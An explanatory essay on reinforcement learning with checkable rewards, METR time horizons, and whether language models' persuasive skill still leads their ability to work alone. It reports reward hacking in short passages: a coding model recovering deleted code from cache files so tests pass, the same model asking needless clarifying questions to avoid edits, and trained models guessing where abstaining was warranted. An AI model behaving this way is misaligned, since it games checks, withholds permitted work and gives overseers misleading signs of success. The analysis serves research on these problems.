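# Is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks ending the lead of persuasion over autonomous work in language models?

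## What was the persuasion-first profile, and why might it be ending?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast quantities of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Developers then train them further to answer questions, hold conversations and use tools. A model has the persuasion-first profile if it is at least as good as people at changing minds but still unreliable at long tasks done alone. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, roughly fit this profile. It could argue about as persuasively as a member of the public, but it failed at most programming tasks that would take a skilled person more than a few minutes.

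Several writers expected the pattern to sharpen, with AI becoming dangerously persuasive well before it could run a project. Since 2024, however, developers have put much of their training effort into tasks whose results a program can check, especially in coding and mathematics. Models now work alone for much longer stretches, so it is no longer obvious that persuasion is ahead of autonomous work. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-4 could complete 4-minute programming tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could complete 12-hour ones.

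### The prediction and its precursors

The best-known statement of the expectation is a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", and thought this might lead to strange outcomes. The University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, showing 3.7 million views.

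In the post, Altman didn't argue for the prediction or define "superhuman". *AI Worship* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the prediction "Clearly true" and forecast religions built around chatbots. About a week later, Fox News found commentators on both sides. Phil Siegel, who founded a centre for simulating responses to threats, thought that some AI had already reached that point. Aiden Buzzetti, the president of a political group called the Bull Moose Project, objected that ChatGPT still invented books and articles. Nobody in either piece offered a measurement.

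The reasoning behind the prediction predates the post. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) suggested that software for influencing people might improve faster than their defences before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Weak forms of such software already existed in advertising and news feeds, and language modelling seemed to be advancing faster than the rest of the field. Kokotajlo expected gradual change, with defences also improving and no huge shift in the overall balance.

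Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, made the case in more detail, drawing heavily on Carl Shulman's ideas. She argued that a model can practise persuasion in conversations that last minutes or hours, and that the trainer quickly learns whether an attempt worked because the listener can report an opinion. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with paid listeners. The model can also imitate skilled human persuaders. Even if the trainer waits several days and rewards the model based on the opinion the listener holds then, Barnes reasoned, learning to persuade is much easier than learning to act in the world over days to years. She therefore expected long-horizon planning to take longer to develop, and found a gap of several years plausible.

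Barnes considered the persuasion-first profile plausible but less than likely. She estimated the chance that each of several levels of persuasive skill would become feasible at least a year before long-horizon strategic planning, given about $100 million of dedicated effort. She gave 15% to the most demanding level, at which a person who knows that the AI may be lying talks with it for as long as they like and, about half the time, comes away trusting it more than other sources of information. She gave 30% to a companion with the influence of a charismatic partner, and 30% to an assistant whose advice people trust more than their friends' advice. She called these "very made-up numbers". She had substantial doubts, because evolution should have left people hard to manipulate and political canvassing seems to have small effects. She also saw a weakness in the feedback, since what people say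 right after a conversation may differ from what they believe or do later.

In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman described a different worry, that a model talking with the whole world could shift opinion without anyone intending it. His host, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) nevertheless declared that 2025 had proved Altman right. That verdict addresses at most half of his 2023 prediction. He predicted that one ability would arrive before the other, and checking that requires some measurement of both.

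### GPT-4 on both measures

Researchers have measured both persuasion and autonomous work in GPT-4. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) found that in ten-minute online debates, the model was about as persuasive as ordinary people when it knew nothing about its opponent, and more persuasive when it had basic personal facts such as age and political affiliation. METR (2026), a research non-profit that tests how well models work alone, puts GPT-4's 50% time horizon at 3.5 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. The estimate from an older set of tasks was 5.4 minutes.

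A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure because models reach the top of individual benchmarks so quickly that the benchmarks cannot compare systems of very different strength. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation. Evaluators time people on each task and have the model attempt each task about eight times. They then fit a logistic curve, which can be written as

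p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where t is the time a person needs, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are numbers that the fit chooses for each model. With b positive, success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the t at which p equals one half, which happens when log t = a/b. For 80% the condition is log t = (a − 1.39)/b, so the 80% horizon is always the shorter of the two. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns, the figure does not give the time for which an agent can act unattended. The minutes belong to the human who did the same task.

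In persuasion studies, the persuasive effect is the average shift in agreement, in percentage points on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control conversation that does not try to persuade. For example, if people who discuss a new tax with a persuasive model end at an average agreement of 58, and similar people who chat with it about gardening end at 50, the persuasive effect is 8 points. Salvi and colleagues used a five-point scale and reported odds, so their percentages are not persuasive effects in this sense.

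Researchers also measure claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 such claims from more than 91,000 conversations, or about five per conversation. Neither measure depends on whether a model intends anything. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes a similar choice in research on deception, where some definitions require only that an output is false or leads to false beliefs.

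GPT-4's two results are hard to compare because the debaters were members of the public recruited online, whereas a time horizon refers to skilled people. Part of the model's apparent lopsidedness therefore comes from comparing its arguments with those of amateurs and its programming with that of professionals. Fairer comparisons would probably shrink the gap, but much of it would remain. An employee who failed half of all jobs lasting three and a half minutes would be of little use on a job lasting a day. METR also thinks its human times are probably too long, because the people it timed knew less about each task than a professional in the post would, and shorter times would lower GPT-4's horizon further. The difference in model versions matters little. The debates used the June 2023 version, and METR's estimates for the March and November versions are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes.

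Persuasion led autonomous work for fairly simple reasons. Written text is full of people arguing, advising and selling, so a model that learns to continue text gets a lot of practice at persuasion, and people can grade a paragraph with little effort. Over a long task, errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects its mistakes gets through 50 steps without an error in only about 36% of attempts.

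### What changed in training

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of attempt that score well. Developers trained early chat models with a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to their preferences. The reward model then scores each new answer in place of a person. Some persuasion studies use a reward model that predicts which messages change minds instead of which answers people prefer. The two targets are similar. Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback tends to create systems that tell people what they want to hear.

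In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores each attempt, for instance by running tests, and training pushes the model towards attempts that pass. If a function for sorting dates puts 29 February in the wrong place, a test can run the model's repaired version on a thousand lists and return a pass or a fail without anyone reading the code.

Choosing a new research direction for a laboratory is a judgment task. No program can score the choice, so experts must assess it, and they may need years to find out whether it was good. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

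Tasks with checkable results can still be long. In an agentic task, a model uses tools over many steps, acting on the results of earlier steps. To fix an online shop that rejects payments, for example, a model might read the error log, edit a file, run the program, read the new error and edit again. If a test at the end checks whether payments go through, RLVR can reward the whole chain of actions.

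This weakens Barnes's argument that persuasion had the advantage because feedback on it was quick and plentiful, while feedback on long work was not. In programming, tests now provide feedback without a paid listener, and eloquence has no effect on the result. Her argument keeps more of its force for the kind of planning she had in mind. Her example was a system able to automate 90% of a chief executive's job over timescales of months, and no test can quickly show whether a company has chosen the right strategy.

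The same limit affects the measurements. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's acknowledgement that a program can score every task in its original set, which tends to leave out open-ended work and value judgments. Lee adds that real jobs connect with other jobs, that goals change during the work, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result was good. A longer time horizon is therefore good evidence of progress on the sort of task that RLVR trains, but weaker evidence about autonomous work in general. METR has begun to address this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, including Barnes, 2026) presents an update to METR's measurements, which Newsroom America reports adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

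### Three meanings of "erasing"

The claim that training on checkable tasks is erasing the persuasion-first profile can mean three things, and the following sections test each.

The mildest claim is that autonomous skill is catching up with persuasion. This could be true even if persuasion is still ahead and improving, as long as autonomous skill is improving faster. Longer time horizons support the claim, but confirming it also requires a record of how persuasion changed over the same years. If models went from matching ordinary people to beating professional persuaders in that time, the gap between the two abilities could have stayed about the same.

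A stronger claim is that autonomous skill has overtaken persuasive skill. This is difficult to test because percentage points of opinion and hours of programming have no common scale. One method is to compare a model with people of similar standing in each field, using experienced engineers for autonomous work and experienced campaigners or debaters for persuasion. Another is to ask which ability first becomes strong enough to do serious harm. The two methods could give different answers for the same model, since it might fall short of a good engineer and still be able to break into a poorly defended network.

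Finally, persuasive skill might itself be declining. A longer time horizon doesn't imply this, because a model can get better at programming without getting worse at arguing. Evidence for a decline would be that newer models persuade less than older ones on the same issues, with similar listeners and the same instructions. But the measured effect could also shrink without any loss of skill, if listeners had grown warier of chatbots or a developer had trained the model to refuse one-sided political argument.

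## How does reinforcement learning on checkable tasks build the skill to work alone?

RLVR improves a model by repeating one step many times. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) is one of the fuller public accounts of this for software work. It describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, trained a model to work inside that editor.

### One training step

In the example of the online shop that rejects payments, the trainer sets up eight copies of the shop's code, each on its own isolated virtual computer, and gives the model the same request in each. The model picks each word at random, weighted by probability, so the attempts differ. In one it reads the error log first, and in another it edits the payment form straight away. When all eight attempts have ended, a program runs the tests on each copy. Two of the eight now accept payments.

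Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compare this kind of training with RLHF. Slightly simplified, the two aims are

RLHF: maximise E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

RLVR: maximise E[ r_ver(x, y) ] − β·KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the task, y is an attempt, π_θ is the model with adjustable weights θ, and E is an average over tasks and attempts. In RLHF, r_φ is the reward model's score for the whole answer. In RLVR, r_ver is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it doesn't. The KL term measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Developers can leave this term out, as Yin and colleagues did in all their runs.

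A pass means little on a task that the model always solves, so trainers usually compare an attempt with what the model could be expected to achieve. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), uses the other attempts in the group for the comparison. The advantage of an attempt is

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

For the shop, the mean is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. A pass therefore gets about +1.73 and a failure about −0.58. Training then moves the weights in the direction

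Σ A · ∇ log π_θ(y | x),

where ∇ log π_θ(y | x) is the direction that makes attempt y more probable. Every word and command in the two passing attempts becomes a little more likely, and everything in the six failures a little less. Nobody tells the model which edit repaired the shop. A pointless detour in a passing attempt gets the same push as the repair, and the error washes out only because similar detours turn up in failed attempts at other tasks.

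*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, as a lower-memory variant of an older algorithm called PPO. PPO normally trains a second network to predict the reward, but GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead.

Developers also change the formula. Cursor, for example, doesn't divide by the standard deviation, because its reward depends on things like length and style as well as correctness. Suppose all eight attempts pass, but four score 1.00 and four score 0.99 because they are wordier. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.005, gives advantages of +1 and −1, about as large as those that separated a working shop from a broken one. Without the division, the advantages are only ±0.005.

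### Why long tasks are hard to train

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore gets no signal from problems just beyond its reach, even though it has the most to learn from them.

Long tasks run into this problem quickly. The earlier model, which gets 98% of its steps right, finishes a 50-step task in 36% of attempts, so only about 3% of its groups of eight contain no success. On a 200-step task, it succeeds in 1.8% of attempts, and 87% of groups contain no success. At 400 steps, over 99% of groups contain none. Real agents correct some of their mistakes, so their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

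Even a successful long attempt teaches a model little for its length. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In pretraining, each token (a word or part of a word) can supply up to 16 bits of information early on and about 3 bits later. A pass or fail supplies at most one bit, and a full bit only when the model succeeds half the time. For the mathematical reasoning of early 2025, a model had to generate 10,000 tokens or more to receive that bit. For software tasks at the edge of what models could then do, Ord guessed a million. He adds that these bit counts are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that a bit about success may be far more useful than a bit about the wording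 of a hasty web comment.

Long attempts also make it harder to tell which action deserves credit for the result. Cursor says that attempts by its later model, Composer 2.5, can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and that a single reward for the whole attempt is an increasingly poor guide to which actions helped. According to Random Chaos, a technology site that summarised the method, Cursor inserts a corrective hint where the model went wrong, sees how the model would have continued with the hint, and trains it to continue that way without the hint.

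Most other remedies aim to keep the success rate away from zero. One is to start from a better model. If a model solves a kind of task once in a thousand attempts, about one in 125 groups of eight attempts contains a success, but if it solves one in twenty, about one group in three does. Cursor tested a version of this by giving three copies of a smaller model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then putting them through identical reinforcement learning runs. The copies that predicted code better before the runs earned more reward afterwards. Developers can also train a model on successful attempts before reinforcement learning begins. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes doing this for travel planning, with 1,198 successful attempts by a stronger model.

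The same project then trained on easy, medium and hard tasks in a ratio of 4:3:3, while Cursor's tasks get harder as training goes on. The travel-planning project also gave partial credit by scoring each plan separately on common sense and on firm requirements such as a budget. Partial credit helps because some plans can score higher than others even when all eight in a group fail, although Ord doubts that a model can get more than a few useful bits from a finer score.

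### From mathematics to software

Mathematics came first because checking a final answer takes almost no effort. *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, which used fixed rules to mark answers right or wrong. The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek that *Nature* published later that year. DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning directly on a pretrained model, with no worked solutions to imitate. According to *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's models, this produced R1-Zero, and the company trained the finished R1 by alternating between supervised training and reinforcement learning.

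R1's attempts were long. Ord puts them at about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers. But R1 wrote each attempt in one go, and nothing outside the model responded until it had finished.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, wrote in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 could use tools to zoom in on a picture, reason about it, run a calculation and then reason further. By 2026 Cursor was training Composer in simulations of real working sessions, with the same tools that its customers' agents use. Each attempt gets a virtual machine with room for a full programming set-up, including a web browser, and a cluster of computers can manage hundreds of thousands of these machines. When the model runs out of room for text, it writes a summary and continues from it. The final reward applies to the summaries too, so the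 model also learns what to write down, which matters a good deal on long jobs done alone.

### The share of computing power

The disclosures suggest that reinforcement learning has grown from a tiny share of training compute to a large one, but few of them measure the same thing. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports 5,000 chip-hours for supervised training and reinforcement learning together, out of 2.788 million, or about 0.2%. *Olmo 3* (2025), which is unusually open about its compute use, still attributes most of its chip-hours to pretraining. SemiAnalysis judged in mid-2025 that laboratories generally used little compute for reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. But at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart that, as Ord reads it, put the two about level.

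Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) gives the clearest statement of how much computing goes into training after pretraining. Cursor increased reinforcement learning twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and post-training, the stages after pretraining, used more computing than pretraining that model had. For Composer 2.5, Cursor gives a figure of 85% of the computing, but this covers "additional training and RL" together, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower by an unknown amount. Small projects can look more extreme because they start from models that others pretrained. *Glasseek* (2026), which describes a search agent, used 1,536 chip-hours for reinforcement learning and 240 for supervised training, but these figures exclude pretraining.

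Reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours also overstates its share of arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 5–20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, against 15–35% in pretraining, because generating attempts uses chips inefficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, an hour of reinforcement learning does half as much arithmetic as an hour of pretraining. Ord describes the leading laboratories as reluctant to share their own figures, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing axis when it published its chart for o1, its first reasoning model.

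### How much of the progress is due to this training?

While agents were improving, developers also improved pretraining and the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Models also began to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Any of these changes could explain a longer time horizon.

SemiAnalysis claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. If the analysts are right about the base model, larger pretraining can't explain OpenAI's progress in those months, though longer thinking or a better harness still could.

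Composer offers a closer comparison, because Cursor says versions 1 and 1.5 share a pretrained model. With twenty times the reinforcement learning, version 1.5 raised the score from 38.0% to 44.2% on CursorBench, the company's own set of tasks from its engineers' work, and from 56.9% to 65.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public set of software repairs in several programming languages. The gains are real but moderate for a twentyfold increase. Composer 1.5 also thinks before it acts, which Cursor calls critical to its intelligence, so some of the gain may come from longer thinking. Composer 2 then reached 61.3% on CursorBench, but Cursor had added both a stage of pretraining on code and more reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

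The harness can affect scores about as much as more training does. Kimi K2.5, the open model from which Cursor built Composer 2, scores 65.1% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, while its developer reports 73.0%. This 7.9-point difference for the same model is nearly as large as the 9 points that accompanied the twentyfold increase in training. Comparisons between models are therefore most informative when they use the same harness, as the comparison between Composer 1 and 1.5 does.

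The effect of longer thinking is harder to separate from the effect of training, because training makes the longer thinking useful. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord compares a reasoning model with its base model and finds that reinforcement learning helps somewhat even when both write the same amount, but most of the improvement comes from chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. A model without this training would waste much of that extra length, so the improvement doesn't divide neatly into a part due to training and a part due to thinking.

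There is also evidence that models can make similar gains without checkable rewards. Yin and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts at a time. When a program marked mathematics problems, the model's score on a standard mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8%. When a reward model scored answers to ordinary chat prompts, with no answer key, the score rose to 79.2%. Both kinds of training also improved coding a good deal, though checkable rewards led to higher scores on one of the two programming tests (61.1% against 56.4%) and on the AIME (14.3% against 11.7%). Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode something about correctness. However, their experiment used short problems and had no agentic tasks, and judging a long answer plausible is very different from knowing whether a shop now accepts payments.

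I'd be wary of putting a number on the share.

### Does it add abilities or only make them reliable?

A model might already be able to solve a problem, but only occasionally. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), by Yue and colleagues, compared base models with the same models after RLVR. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds.

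A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose training makes a model more reliable but slightly narrower, raising its success rate on problem A from 30% to 90% and lowering it on problem B from 2% to zero. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 16%. With 100 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, while the trained model still solves only A.

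One reply is that many of those lucky successes are guesses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that RLVR then has an advantage at every k. This reply is weaker if the written reasoning didn't produce the answer, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) finds that rewarding correct answers doesn't ensure that the reasoning produces them.

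Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe ProRL, a much longer run that periodically resets its reference model. Its developers report that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the base model did not, and that the gains were largest where the base model had struggled. In Cursor's training, too, average performance and the best of several attempts rose together. Yin and colleagues found that their trained models beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32. But Yue and colleagues saw the base model overtake trained models at anywhere from tens to hundreds of attempts, so 32 may be too few to show whether that would happen here.

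Tu and colleagues think loose measurement explains part of the disagreement. Some studies allow the trained model more attempts than the base model, or use test problems that were already in the training data, and several well-known gains shrink or vanish when both models are tested under the same conditions. A result from Yin and colleagues also fits the sceptical view. Training on mathematics raised their model's score on a programming test by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming. The model can hardly have learned to program from competition mathematics, so the training probably brought out skill it already had.

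The distinction between improving a model's reliability and giving it a new ability matters less for autonomous work. A model that gets 98% of steps right finishes a 500-step task about once in 24,000 attempts, while one that gets 99.9% right finishes it 61% of the time. A researcher could call that an improvement in reliability, since the weaker model would eventually succeed, but an employer would call it a new ability. The employer also can't use a hundred attempts unless somebody can tell which one worked. I think Yue and colleagues are probably right about many short RLVR runs on mathematics, but I don't think this is a good reason to expect agents to stop improving.

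### Can developers keep scaling it?

Ord mainly argues that reinforcement learning now takes too much compute to scale much further. In two charts that OpenAI published for o1, a hundredfold increase in thinking at run time raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A later chart for o3 shows roughly the same rate, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

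Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap while the starting amount was tiny. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold adds 9% to the total cost of training. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord therefore expected perhaps one more cheap jump. After that, he expected progress to depend on models thinking longer, which users pay for every time.

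Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains come largely with longer outputs but argues that the 10,000-fold figure is based on too little data. OpenAI's charts have few points and no numbers on the computing axis, and better algorithms can change the slope. In one study of training at smaller scale, a newer method improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, which means long thinking doesn't stay expensive. It also notes that reinforcement learning has made some tasks possible, including many in METR's set, that earlier models couldn't have done with any amount of extra thinking.

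Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it applies to a fixed training method, and developers keep changing their methods. A score on one mathematics competition also only roughly indicates how long an agent can work. Claude Opus 4.6, which can complete 12-hour programming tasks, appeared about four months after his essay. Its release so soon afterward doesn't refute him, because he allowed for another jump.

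### What a passed check proves

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei claims that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify a solution, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Anyone can quickly see whether a site like Instagram works, even though a team needs years to build one. Diets are harder to verify, because someone can invent one in a moment but needs years to find out whether it is healthy.

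Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks are easy to verify and AI has solved most of them. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks rarely become popular, so his evidence includes few of the cases that could count against him. "Proportional" is best read loosely, since verifiability has no unit. His conditions also cover the effort of checking an attempt but not the effort of making one. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, addresses this in a passage reproduced by Willison (2025), where he asks that a model be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently. A job that takes an agent two days may be slow to practise even if the result is quick to check.

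Wei's condition that the check must track quality is the hardest to meet. Training rewards whatever passes, so a model that finds a way to pass without doing the work will do that more often, which is called reward hacking. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor deleted features from working programs and had the model rebuild them until the existing tests passed. According to Random Chaos, the model sometimes recovered the deleted material from leftover cache files and compiled code instead. In those cases, passing the tests was not evidence that the model could write the feature.

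Reward hacking can also look like considerate behaviour. Cursor found that Composer had begun asking clarifying questions when an edit was risky, because the reward function never penalised the model for code it didn't write. Each question was reasonable on its own, but the model was making fewer and fewer edits, so Cursor had to change the reward.

Pass-or-fail scoring also encourages guessing, because a wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn zero. Tu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1 on factual questions and found that V3 left 480 unanswered, while R1 left 81. R1 was more accurate on the questions both models attempted, but its accuracy on those only it attempted was modest. Smaller models changed in the same way after supervised training on reasoning, so reinforcement learning is not the only cause. The habit is harmful in an agent working alone, because nobody is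 there to notice that it should have stopped and asked.

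## How fast has the length of tasks that agents can finish grown?

In March 2023, GPT-4 could finish tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Both figures come from METR, though from different sets of tasks. Between the two models, task length doubled about every four and a half months. Growth has probably been somewhat faster since 2024, but for much of 2026 the leading models were too strong for METR's tasks, which made their scores very uncertain.

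### From timed people to a time horizon

METR built its task suite from three collections: very short software tasks, longer programming and reasoning tasks, and research-engineering problems that take most of a day. A person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier, for example, and about four hours to train an image model that resists interference.

METR pays skilled people to attempt the tasks, with bonuses for speed or success. A person fails by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or passing an eight-hour limit. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. The models have no time limit and a generous limit on how much text they can use.

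METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives two reasons for measuring difficulty by length, which might seem crude because an hour of typing is easier than an hour of mathematics. Agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step, and the time an expert needs strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

In the logistic curve that METR fits to these results, the slope matters as much as the points where success crosses 50% and 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both points for that model on METR's original suite: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, and 27 minutes at 80%. Written in terms of odds, the curve is

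ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·log₂ t,

so each doubling of the length t lowers the log-odds of success by b. At 50% the odds are 1 to 1, and at 80% they are 4 to 1, a difference of ln 4, or 1.39. The two lengths, 289 and 27 minutes, differ by a factor of 10.7, which is 3.42 doublings. Therefore b = 1.39/3.42 = 0.41, and since e^−0.41 is about 0.67, the odds fall by a third with each doubling.

That is a shallow curve. It gives Opus 4.5 about a 40% chance of success on a task of nearly ten hours and a 31% chance on one of nineteen hours, but it also has the model failing one two-minute task in twenty. If the model made errors at a constant rate per minute, like the earlier agent that gets 98% of its steps right, a 50% horizon of 289 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. The actual 80% horizon is 27 minutes, which suggests that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how hard they are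 for a model. A success rate of 50% at five hours could mean that Opus 4.5 solves half of such tasks nearly every time and the other half hardly ever. An employer would find that more useful than a 50% chance on every task, provided somebody knew in advance which tasks the model could solve.

### The record from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

In January 2026 METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and remeasured 14 models. The first five rows of this table come from those measurements. The intervals show how much the estimates vary when METR randomly resamples its tasks and runs.

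| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | METR |
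| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | Lee |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others, because METR corrected its calculation in March 2026. It had found a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are thin (METR, 2026). The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on older ones. METR first estimated 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and Lee reports the corrected figure of 12 hours.

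The table's figure for Opus 4.5 comes from the earlier version. A full 20% cut would lower it from 5 hours 20 minutes to 4 hours 16 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon would then be 2.8 times its predecessor's instead of 2.25 times, so mixing the two versions can make growth look slower than it was. The record also has gaps because METR has limited staff and skips some releases.

### Competing doubling times

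METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. The estimate depends on the year the line starts and on the task suite.

| Models released since | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The top row barely changes because METR reused the old figures for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. Forecasts depend heavily on which row is used. The horizon grows 3.6-fold in a year if it doubles every 196 days, and 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days. If a model can now finish a week's work, its successor a year later would finish three and a half weeks of work on the slower trend, or about four months on the faster one.

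Measured growth is faster on the new suite because it lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for choosing them. METR also switched to new testing software, but that seems to have mattered less. On the original tasks, the switch raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 minutes to 164 and lowered o3 from 94 to 78.

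Doublings in task length also don't all represent the same increase in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems using item-response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the candidates together. He also replaced METR's straight-line relationship between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve. That curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a two-minute one. Elsewhere it is close to METR's line. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

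The leading models crossed most of that flat stretch in 2024. GPT-4o, released in May, had a horizon of 5 or 6 minutes, and o1, released in December, had a horizon of 40 minutes. A trend line that starts in 2024 therefore includes a sevenfold increase that needed comparatively little new ability.

The later growth can't have come from the same source. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 both lie above the flat stretch, at 60 and 320 minutes, and Anthropic released them 273 days apart. The doubling time between them is

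273 / log₂(320/60) = 273 / 2.42 ≈ 113 days.

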